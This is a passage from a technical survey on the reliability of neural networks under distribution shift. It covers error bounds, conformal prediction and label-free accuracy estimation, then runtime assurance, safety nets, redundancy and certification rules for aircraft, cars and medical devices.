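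The other bound uses the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. The inputs that the network gets wrong are one such set, so its error can rise by at most d. If d is 0.2, an error of 1% can rise to at most 21%.

Neither bound is much use for wholly new inputs. If 20% of the inputs in use never occurred in training and the rest are as before, w is infinite and the first bound is useless. The distance d is 0.2, so the second bound still gives 21%, but only by counting every new input as an error. If all the inputs are new, d is 1 and the second bound exceeds 100%. For this reason, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, consider total variation unsuitable for out-of-distribution data. To a doctor, tissue slides with a new stain may look similar to slides with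 the old one, but they may not match any possible old-stain slide pixel for pixel.

The second bound is even less useful for meeting safety targets. To guarantee an error below 1 in 10,000 this way, d itself has to be below 1 in 10,000.

Both bounds require the correct label for each input to stay the same. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version that lets labels change by adding a term for the average change. Measuring that term requires labels from the new distribution.

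### The domain-adaptation bound

Total variation compares two distributions on every possible set of inputs, including sets that have nothing to do with the network's mistakes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published a more selective bound in 2010. It compares the distributions only on sets where two of the rules that training could produce disagree. If h is the trained network, the bound is

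error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + D + λ.

D is the largest change, between P and Q, in how often two of the available rules disagree. The joint error λ is the lowest total that any single available rule can achieve when its errors under P and Q are added together. If f is the rule with that lowest total, the proof takes three steps:

1. If h is wrong on an input from Q, then either h disagrees with f or f is wrong too.
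2. h and f disagree at most D more often under Q than under P.
3. If h and f disagree on an input from P, at least one of them is wrong.

Together these give the error of h under P, plus D, plus the two errors of f, which add up to λ.

In the cow example, suppose that training can produce only two rules, one that uses the background and one that uses the animal's shape. The network learns the background rule, which is wrong on 5% of the training distribution and 50% of pictures from a new country. The shape rule is wrong 10% of the time in each place, so λ is 20%. The two rules disagree on 14% of the training pictures and 50% of the new ones, so D is 36 points. The bound is 5% + 36% + 20% = 61%, and the network's true error is 50%.

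The developer can measure the error under P on held-out data. Estimating D requires only unlabelled pictures from the new country, because D depends on whether the rules agree with each other, not on whether they are right. But λ includes the errors of f in the new country, and Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ generally can't be estimated without labels from that country.

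D is easy to measure for two rules but not for a deep network. Stavropoulos points out that computing discrepancies like D can be intractable even for simple sets of rules. A large network can also represent so many rules that two of them may well agree on the training pictures and disagree on nearly all the new ones. D would then be close to 1, and the bound would be no better than one based on total variation.

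Developers can try to lower D by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Stavropoulos warns that this can raise λ by any amount without the developer noticing.

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, by Chen and Xia (2025), addresses wholly new inputs. Existing definitions of concept shift compare the right answers to the same input under P and Q, which is impossible if the input occurs under only one of them. Chen and Xia instead use optimal transport, which matches inputs from one distribution to nearby inputs from the other, and give an algorithm for estimating the resulting bound from samples. However, an algorithm needs either labels from the new distribution or further assumptions to detect whether the right answers have changed.

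### Identical pictures, different error rates

To see why, suppose the cow example includes a second new country, where classifying by background is right 90% of the time and classifying by shape only 50%.

| | Shape right | Background right | Pictures on which they disagree | Network's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Country B | 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

If cows and camels are equally common, each of the four combinations of shape and background makes up 25% of the pictures in both countries. The unlabelled pictures are therefore statistically identical, but the network's error rate is five times as high in A as in B. No method that uses only these pictures and the training data can determine which error rate applies.

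Covariate shift would rule out both countries, because the right answers for a given combination have changed since training. But covariate shift isn't enough for a guarantee either. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions:

- the unlabelled distributions are similar;
- one of the available rules has a low error on both;
- the right answer for each input stays the same.

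They proved that if either of the first two assumptions fails, the others can't guarantee success. For example, suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and have the answer "yes", and all new inputs lie between 2 and 3. The rules "always yes" and "yes below 1.5" both fit the training data. Either rule could be right for the new inputs, even if the correct answer for each input never changes.

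Even when the assumptions hold, a learner may need an impractical amount of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. One reason is that small samples rarely show whether two distributions overlap. Two samples of 1,000 inputs, drawn uniformly at random from the same million, would have only about one input in common. In the paper's positive results, however, most of the data can be unlabelled, which is much cheaper to collect.

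Testable learning with distribution shift, a recent theoretical framework, therefore lets the learner reject the task after seeing labelled training data and unlabelled new data. The learner must output a rule if the inputs' distribution hasn't changed. Whenever it outputs a rule, the rule's error must be at most λ, plus the lowest training error any available rule can achieve, plus a small margin ε. Stavropoulos shows how to remove the training-error term, which would lower the bound by at most 5 points in the cow example, but λ remains.

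These methods are also far from practical for deep networks. Stavropoulos gives a running time of roughly n^(1/ε²) for learning a flat boundary between two classes when the n input numbers are normally distributed in training. For a margin ε of 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100.

### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set of distributions near P and trains the network to do as well as possible on the worst of them:

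minimise, over the network's parameters, the highest average loss under any Q in the set.

The practical effect depends on the set of distributions. If the set contains every distribution in which no input is more than w times as frequent as in the training data, the worst one puts all its weight on the examples with the highest losses. For w = 10, training minimises the average loss on the worst tenth of the examples. If a network is wrong on 1% of all inputs, that tenth contains all the errors and has an error rate of 10%, which is the limit that the simple bound gives.

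Group reweighting is the version in which the set contains all mixtures of known groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. It protects against any change in how common the groups are, but not against a group that nobody defined. In the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which used the training domains as the groups, it did slightly worse than plain training.

Another choice is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every picture becomes slightly redder, the total variation distance may be 1, but the Wasserstein distance is small. A set based on it can therefore include completely new inputs if they are close to old ones. Earlier work turned this into a guarantee by limiting how fast the network's loss can change as the input moves. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the inputs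 by ε on average raises the average loss by at most L × ε. Kumar and colleagues object that L becomes extremely large for deep networks, which makes the guarantee useless.

DRO can also concentrate training on mislabelled examples. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet's standard test set are wrong. If the training set had a similar error rate, a network that classified every picture correctly would have its highest losses on the mislabelled ones. These could make up to 60% of the tenth of examples with the highest losses, and training would push the network to reproduce the wrong labels.

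### Certified accuracy under colour changes

Kumar and colleagues avoid the need for L by adding randomness. Their method applies a random transformation, such as a colour change, to each input before the network sees it. Even if a picture's colours have already shifted, the randomised versions of the old and new pictures overlap, and the network can't behave differently on the part they share. This limits the change in average accuracy:

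|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| ≤ ψ(ε),

where ε bounds the Wasserstein distance between P and Q, and ψ depends on the random transformation. For normally distributed changes with standard deviation σ,

ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Kumar and colleagues measure colour shifts in doublings, so a change of 1 could double the intensity of red relative to the other colours. With σ = 10 and an average change of 1, accuracy can fall by at most 4 percentage points. A randomised network that scored 85% in testing would keep at least 81%.

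For some transformations, the guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the shift. Kumar and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 under colour shifts of any size by keeping one of the three colour channels at random and rescaling it to full brightness. A colour shift multiplies each channel by a constant, which the rescaling cancels, so the network receives the same inputs as before. For hue, the method rotates the colours by a random angle, and the certified accuracy was 87.9%.

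These figures are high, but the guarantee holds because the network can no longer use the information that changes. This restriction may lower accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points, since the 200-layer network that Jo and Bengio tested was about 95% accurate on the same data, although the two networks differ in other ways.

The certificate also takes far less computation than the randomised-smoothing certificates for single pictures. It needs one run of the network per picture instead of 100,000, and the calculation for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds. But it covers only the average accuracy, not any particular answer.

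The main limitation is the definition of distance. If no colour shift turns one picture into another, the distance between them is infinite. The guarantee therefore covers the same kinds of scene under different lighting, but not a new city, because its streets aren't recoloured versions of the old ones. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their distances may not suit more complicated changes, such as weather.

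### Conformal prediction

Instead of bounding the error of a single answer, a system can give a set of answers that usually contains the right one. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, chooses the size of the set so that it contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, or at any other rate the developer picks. For a network that predicts a number, the simplest version has three steps:

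1. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training, and record how far the network's prediction is from the right answer on each.
2. For 90% coverage, find the error that ranks 0.9 × (n + 1) from the smallest, rounding up. With 99 examples, that is the 90th smallest.
3. For each new input, output the range from the prediction minus that error to the prediction plus that error.

The proof assumes only that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new example's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, because larger errors produce wider ranges.

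Coverage is an average over all inputs, so a shift in the mix of inputs can lower it. Suppose the ranges contain the right answer for 92% of bright pictures and 52% of dim ones. Coverage is 90% when 5% of the pictures are dim, but falls to 72% when half are.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Each gets a weight proportional to

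w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

the ratio of the input's frequency in use to its frequency in training. The 90% cut-off then uses the weighted errors, with the new input's own weight placed on an infinitely large error. In the kitchen, each dim example has a weight of 10 and each bright one about 0.53.

Weighting makes the data less informative. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

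which for 1,000 pictures, 50 of them dim, is only about 190. As an input becomes rarer in training, its weight grows, until the infinite error determines the cut-off and the output range covers every possible answer. For an input that could never have occurred in training, the ratio is undefined. *JAWS*, a 2022 paper on auditing uncertainty, gives the formal condition, which is that every set of inputs with a positive probability in use must also have one in training.

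Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five numerical inputs. They created a shift by resampling the test data so that some values of two inputs became more common. The table shows average coverage over 5,000 trials with a target of 90%.

| Method | Test data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unshifted | 90.2% |
| Ordinary | Shifted | 82.2% |
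| Weighted with the true ratios | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted with estimated ratios | Shifted | 91.0% |

Without weights, the shift nearly doubled the share of missed answers. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratios by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and these estimates worked as well as the true ratios. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p). The method needs no labels for the new inputs.

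The test was favourable, since every shifted example came from the original data. Even so, one of the two classifiers gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probability at 0.99. With photographs from two hospitals, a good classifier might be almost certain about every picture, and the weights would then carry almost no useful information.

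Later work weakens some of the conditions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same weighting to label shift, using the change in how common each answer is. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the method of Tibshirani and colleagues assumes the new distribution doesn't depend on the training data. This assumption fails when, for example, a laboratory uses a network's predictions to choose its next experiments. The paper builds on methods that account for such feedback.

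*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage using unlabelled data. It replaces the unknown errors on new inputs with two estimates, one meant to be too high and the other too low. The true errors lay between these estimates in most of the experiments, but this is not guaranteed. The bound may also be loose if nothing is known about the shift.

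Conformal methods can also be used to decide which of a network's labels to accept. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that limits the share of wrong labels among those it accepts, but this limit is not guaranteed under distribution shift. As the researchers made stronger brightness changes to ImageNet pictures, the error rate among accepted labels stayed fairly stable, but the method accepted fewer of the correct labels. Brightness changes are a mild test, so this is weak evidence about how the method would perform with images from a new camera or hospital.

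### Estimating accuracy without labels

An accuracy estimate with no guarantee may still be useful if it is usually close. The simplest method averages the network's confidence over the new inputs, so an average of 80% gives an estimated accuracy of 80%.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which corrects for networks that are too confident overall. If a network is right on 90% of held-out pictures, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those pictures exceed, say 0.7. If 75% of the new pictures exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. They report estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method requires that the share of new pictures above the threshold still match the network's accuracy on them.

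Baek, Jiang and colleagues found in 2022 that when networks' accuracies on old and new data lie on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on nearly the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which require no labels, and use it to predict accuracy on new data. Suppose the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3 on the stretched scale of Miller and colleagues. A network with 95% accuracy on old data is at 1.645 on that scale, so its predicted value on new data is 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.3 = 1.016, or about 85% accuracy. The method is less promising for data like the tissue slides, where the accuracies followed no line.

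*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) measured the accuracy of such estimates. A confidence-based method generally became less accurate as the distribution of the detector's answers moved away from that in training. Another method, POT, which uses the proportions of labels in the training data as its reference, showed no such trend, and most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true value. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance, but the true error rate could be 15% when the estimate is 5%.

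Mohammad and Younis compared nine label-free estimators for choosing between vision-language models. On questions about random objects, choosing with the best estimator gave an error rate 1.5 points above that of the best model. On one collection where 80% of the questions were misleading, the gap was 11.6 points, about the same as for a random choice. The worst failures came from pictures with pasted text saying that a visible object was absent. The misled models still had an average confidence of 86%, compared with 94% on clean pictures, and selection by methods such as ATC gave models more than 40 points worse than the best one.

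Improving the estimator cannot eliminate this risk. In the cow example, the best predictor's confidence is 99.4% when shape and background agree and 68% when they disagree. Its average confidence is about 84% in both new countries, but its true accuracy is 50% in country A and 90% in country B. Agreement between networks is also the same in both countries. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that estimating accuracy on new data is as hard as finding the best predictor for that data.

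### Which assumptions can be checked?

Each method replaces missing labels with an assumption about the shift. The table lists these assumptions and what a user could check with unlabelled data alone.

| Method | Assumption | What unlabelled data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio bound | Right answers unchanged, no input more than w times as frequent | The ratio, if a few numbers describe the input |
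| Total-variation bound | Right answers unchanged, distance at most d | The distance, in the same simple cases |
| Domain-adaptation bound | One available rule works well on old and new data | Changes in disagreement, but not λ |
| DRO | The new distribution is in the chosen set | Changes in known groups, if users can identify them |
| Accuracy certificate | Only the chosen transformation occurs, by at most ε on average | The size of the change, if nothing else has changed |
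| Weighted conformal prediction | Right answers unchanged, ratio known | An estimate of the ratio |
| Confidence-based estimate | Confidence keeps its relation to accuracy | Nothing about that relation |
| Agreement between networks | Accuracy follows the agreement line | The agreement line, but not accuracy |

Some of these checks are realistic when physical measurements describe the conditions. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) estimated how often a network for autonomous aircraft fails to detect a runway. In their example, they described each approach by its distance from the runway and its angle of descent, and assumed that the angles have a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.3°. They stopped the calculation early, at a failure probability of 0.0058 per approach, to show what a developer could do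 when the estimate exceeds the requirement, which was 0.0001. One option was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

An aircraft can record its angle of descent, so an operator can check whether the assumed frequencies are right. But even a moderate error in them makes the simple bounds useless. If the true standard deviation were 0.6°, approaches at 4° would be 32 times as common as assumed, those at 5° would be nearly nine million times as common, and the total variation distance would be about 0.32. The operator would have to recalculate the failure probability with the new frequencies, which is possible if the simulation covers those angles. A change outside the two measurements, such as unfamiliar runway markings, would not show up in the angles.

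None of the checks in the table can establish that the right answers are unchanged. Labelling a modest number of inputs from the new conditions avoids this problem because the error can then be measured directly. With 400 labelled inputs and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. When Mohammad and Younis chose models using 400 labelled questions, the chosen models were 0.4 to 1.3 points worse than the best one on new images from three collections. Choosing by average confidence did equally well on one collection but was 7.5 and 8.1 points behind on the other two. The labelled inputs must come from the conditions in which the network will work, and the measured error holds only while those conditions last.

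## Can a dependable system be built around an undependable network?

Engineers have long built dependable machines from unreliable parts by arranging the parts so that no single failure causes an accident. The simplest such arrangement pairs a neural network with a conventional program that can take over. This program can be slower and less capable than the network, as long as it keeps the system safe.

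### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple, verified one. A monitor selects which of the two controls the system. In aviation, this kind of design is called runtime assurance.

The monitor requires the set R of situations from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. At each check, the monitor calculates the worst that the network could do before the next check. If the system would still be in R, the network keeps control. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The system therefore never leaves R, whatever the network does.

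Take a vehicle that travels towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s². Before the next check, it could travel another 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake once the wall is less than 43.2 metres away. The calculation makes no assumption about the network's training, so the guarantee also holds when the network meets unfamiliar inputs.

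The monitor relies on the brakes working as specified. On ice, where the vehicle might brake at only 1 m/s², it would need 200 metres to stop. The monitor also needs the distance to the wall. Radar can measure that without a neural network, but if the danger is a "No Entry" sign, the network may be the only part that can recognise it, and the monitor would then have no independent way to check for the sign.

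Fenn and colleagues report compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, but describe several problems with using it for learned functions. Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. A monitor that checks whether the system has left its operational design domain needs a complete description of that domain, which is hard to write for a camera. When the whole function needs Level A, the strictest level, current practice accepts Level C for the complex part only if the monitor and the simple controller meet Level A and the monitor catches every failure of the complex part in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for a neural network.

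They also discuss designs that avoid judging each answer:

- A separate sensor can check for conditions known to harm the network's performance, such as poor light. This protects only against conditions that the designers thought of.
- The system can replace an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value. For example, it could assume an icy road whenever the network is unsure how well the tyres grip. This fails if the network is confidently wrong, as networks often are on unfamiliar inputs.
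- The system can enlarge the box that a network draws around each object it detects. The enlargement can be large enough to guarantee that the box contains the whole object, provided the original box is no less accurate than those in training. But if the network misses the object, there is no box to enlarge.

### Safety nets

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of protection, a safety net that combines a neural network with a table of all the network's mistakes. They built it for simplified versions of ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots or unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

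The original ACAS X advice comes from a table that lists the best action for each combination of positions, speeds and other values. Even a much reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer has about 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space. The proofs about ACAS Xu networks cover selected properties of such networks, whereas a safety net is meant to reproduce all the advice. Building and using it takes three steps:

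1. Train a network on every entry in the table.
2. Run the network on every entry again, and store each one it gets wrong, with the right advice, in a table of exceptions.
3. In flight, round the measurements to the nearest entry. If that entry is among the exceptions, return the stored advice. Otherwise use the network's answer.

The table shows the results for the two systems. HCAS gives advice on turning and VCAS on climbing or descending.

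| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system gives the same advice as the original table for every entry. A worse network would need more exceptions, but the system would be just as correct. The network is trained on every input it will run on, so it never has to generalise, and Christensen and colleagues therefore treat overfitting as harmless.

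The guarantee doesn't cover values between the entries. HCAS uses 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced. If that aircraft is 10,000 feet away, rounding its direction can therefore shift its apparent position sideways by almost 800 feet. The original systems interpolate between entries instead of rounding. An earlier safety net, which Damour and colleagues described in 2021, was proved correct over continuous regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

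The space saving is also less impressive than it seems. Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, but the nets are for HCAS and VCAS, which are much simpler. HCAS has about 2.2 million entries and VCAS about 36.5 million. Plain lists with one byte of advice per entry would take about 2.1 MiB and 34.8 MiB, each less than the corresponding safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS net to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list. Saving space matters more for the full ACAS Xu, where a single part has about 1.2 billion entries, but they haven't built a safety net for it.

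Safety nets work for functions with a short list of possible inputs and a known right answer for each. Camera images meet neither condition, because even a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, and nobody has a table of the right label for each. The method therefore can't help with the perception errors that distribution shift causes.

### How to divide a failure target

A network that does only part of a job may not need to be as reliable as the whole system. Durand and colleagues illustrate this with notional targets for an aircraft that lands using a camera.

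| Function | Failure | Severity | Allowed failures per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Heading | No heading | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Location | Wrong latitude | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Height above ground | No estimate | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Runway detection | Runway not detected | Major | 10⁻⁴ |

Only runway detection uses a neural network. It may fail 100,000 times as often as the attitude function, because it doesn't operate the aircraft's controls and conventional subsystems limit and monitor its output. If a missed runway causes a crash only when a separate safeguard also fails, then

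P(crash) = P(runway missed) × P(safeguard fails, given that the runway was missed).

To keep the combined failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per approach when the network fails once in 10,000 approaches, the safeguard can fail in at most 1 in 100,000 of the cases where the network has failed. Reliability on ordinary approaches isn't enough, because if both use the same camera and fog obscures the view, the safeguard may fail almost every time the network does.

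A looser target also makes testing practical. Pai calculated how many pictures are needed to test the "No Entry" sign detector. The detector would just meet its target if the network missed 12.4% of pictures, and Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10%. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent test pictures:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true error rates, and δ limits the chance of a larger difference. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 10% and 12.4%, and δ to 0.001, which gives 26,393 pictures. At ten seconds each, people could label them in about 73 hours, compared with 300,000 hours for the target that Lohn derived. The pictures still have to represent the conditions of use.

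### Two channels that fail together

Another way to meet a strict target is to use two channels, such as two separately trained networks, so that the system fails only if both do. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses.

In practice, some failures have a common cause. If p is the failure rate of each channel and β is the share of failures that hit both at once, then

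P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 uses |
| 1% | 91,000 uses |
| 10% | 9,900 uses |
| 50% | 2,000 uses |

If the two channels share a tenth of their failures, the second channel makes the system about 10 times safer instead of 1,000 times. A third channel hardly helps if the common causes affect it too, because the term βp stays the same.

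Channels can fail together even if separate teams built them without sharing any work. Eckhardt and Lee explained this for conventional software in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly developed program fails on input x. The chance that two such programs both fail is the average of θ(x)², which equals

p² + the variance of θ(x).

If two networks each fail with probability p, and their failures on any given input are independent, the probability that both fail is p² only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each network has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one, and 1% of inputs are hard. Each network then fails once in 1,000 uses, so p² is one in 1,000,000, but both fail together once in 10,000. If a distribution shift makes half the inputs hard, each network fails in 5% of uses and both fail together in 0.5%, fifty times as often as before.

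Experiments confirm that failures overlap. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The image networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained show the same problem. Two copies of ResNet-50 each labelled 25.9% of ObjectNet pictures correctly, but they gave the same label to 49.1%. Both were right on at most 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23.2%. A system that accepted a label whenever the two copies agreed would therefore be wrong on at least 47% of the labels it accepted.

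Those copies had the same design and training data, so some overlap is unsurprising. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared many language models from different companies in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, the figure would be 33%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the difference, but shared errors are just as hard to catch by comparing answers, whatever causes them.

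Channels that use different physical principles share fewer causes of failure. Darkness can hide an obstacle from two cameras, however different their networks are, but not from radar. A person may also be a better second channel than another network, because people and networks tend to fail on different pictures. Neither option removes all common causes. Heavy rain can affect both a camera and a radar, and a tired driver may not be watching when the network fails.

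### Rules for aircraft

The existing software guideline, DO-178C, already leaves some room for neural networks at its lower levels. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argue in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a network can meet all the objectives for Level D, which covers software whose failure would have only minor effects. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code, and the objectives for those requirements don't apply at Level D.

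At Level C and above, developers must trace low-level requirements to the higher-level ones they implement, but nobody can say which requirement an individual number in a network serves. Developers must also show that their tests cover the requirements and the code. The usual measures of code coverage mean little for a network, because every input passes through the same simple arithmetic. A single random input can execute 100% of the code while revealing almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

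This is a problem for runtime assurance, which needs the network to meet at least Level C when the whole function needs Level A. Christensen and colleagues cite research that extended the conventional approach to Level C for a few functions, including runway-sign classification. That work supports the case for certification, but it isn't approval from an authority.

European regulators are writing additional rules. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, distinguishes four levels of AI by how much people remain in control:

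| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without affecting decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Acts under human oversight |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention |

EASA's current guidance, the second issue of its AI concept paper, dates from March 2024 and covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA asks for evidence that the training data represent the intended conditions, that the network meets its requirements, and that its behaviour is stable throughout the operational design domain. It also asks for a quantified limit on the network's error on new inputs. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges in the guidance that the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks.

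On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its guidance, extending it from machine learning to AI in general, and invited comments until 12 August. Christensen and colleagues report that the proposal splits the requirement for an error limit into two objectives, one met before testing and one after. Large networks would still struggle to meet the first, but a safety net could meet the second because its developers check every possible input.

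The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says the document responds to the European Union's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. It was still a proposal in September 2026, when Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

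The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have had a joint committee since 2019 to fill the gaps in the existing documents. Its main standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

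A first European approval may be close. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the manager of EASA's AI programme said an AI-based traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September overview of its AI work mentions no such approval, so there is no clear public evidence that a neural network has been certified for an airliner at any of the higher levels.

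### Rules for cars and medical devices

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the safety standards for road vehicles to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO issues before it has agreed on a full standard. Developers who follow it derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage the training and test data, and write an argument that the result is safe enough. It supplements ISO 26262, which mainly addresses faults, and ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a fault. ISO 21448 is often more relevant to neural networks, because a network that misses a pedestrian may be working exactly as built.

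The operational design domain is central to the rules for both cars and aircraft. Durand and colleagues say it should include how often each condition will occur. For a car, it might specify motorways, daylight and speeds up to 60 km/h. A developer can then test the network under those conditions and make the car hand over control when they aren't met. This reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs, but a list of conditions can't include every object that might appear on a motorway in daylight.

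Authorities have approved cars and medical devices that contain learned components. In 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which could drive by itself in slow motorway traffic. The approval covered the vehicle's system under a United Nations regulation, but didn't establish that a network inside the system met a particular integrity level.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. In the trial behind the decision, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and missed the other 13%. That miss rate would be unacceptable for almost any safety function in an aircraft. In medicine, many patients might otherwise never be examined, and those whose disease the program misses can be tested again later. An authority can therefore certify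 a learned component if it accepts a measured error rate that is high by aviation standards.

### Proof against a model of the world

Simplex proves that a vehicle will stop before it reaches a wall, given certain assumptions about its brakes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to apply this kind of proof to whole AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

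- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be probabilistic. For example, the verifier might prove that, under the world model, the chance of a harmful outcome within a year is below one in a million. The proof could cover the AI itself or a simpler program that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Other people could check the proof by machine, so they wouldn't have to trust the AI that produced it.

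Unlike a robustness certificate, such a proof could be about the harm itself, for example a collision. But someone has to describe mathematically everything that affects the outcome.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the proposal fails because a proof concerns symbols. It applies to the physical world only as far as the model matches the world and the measurements put into it are right, and no proof can establish either. In the braking example, a vehicle on ice hits the wall even though the calculation remains valid. Dickson also argues that the dangers that most worry AI researchers are among the hardest to model. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would require a far more accurate model of the human body than anyone has.

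One reply is that a world model can include a range of possibilities instead of one exact description, and the proof can cover the worst of them. If the model allows for ice, the monitor will keep a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second at least 200 metres from the wall, or slow it down. This makes the proof more trustworthy but the system less useful, and the range can still leave something out.

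Another reply is to keep checking the world model during use. If the vehicle brakes gently and slows less than predicted, the system can detect the error and switch to a more cautious controller. This is Simplex again, with the world model as the monitored component. It works if the error shows before any serious harm and the cautious controller doesn't depend on the same mistake. It would not help if an action's first unexpected effect were a disaster.

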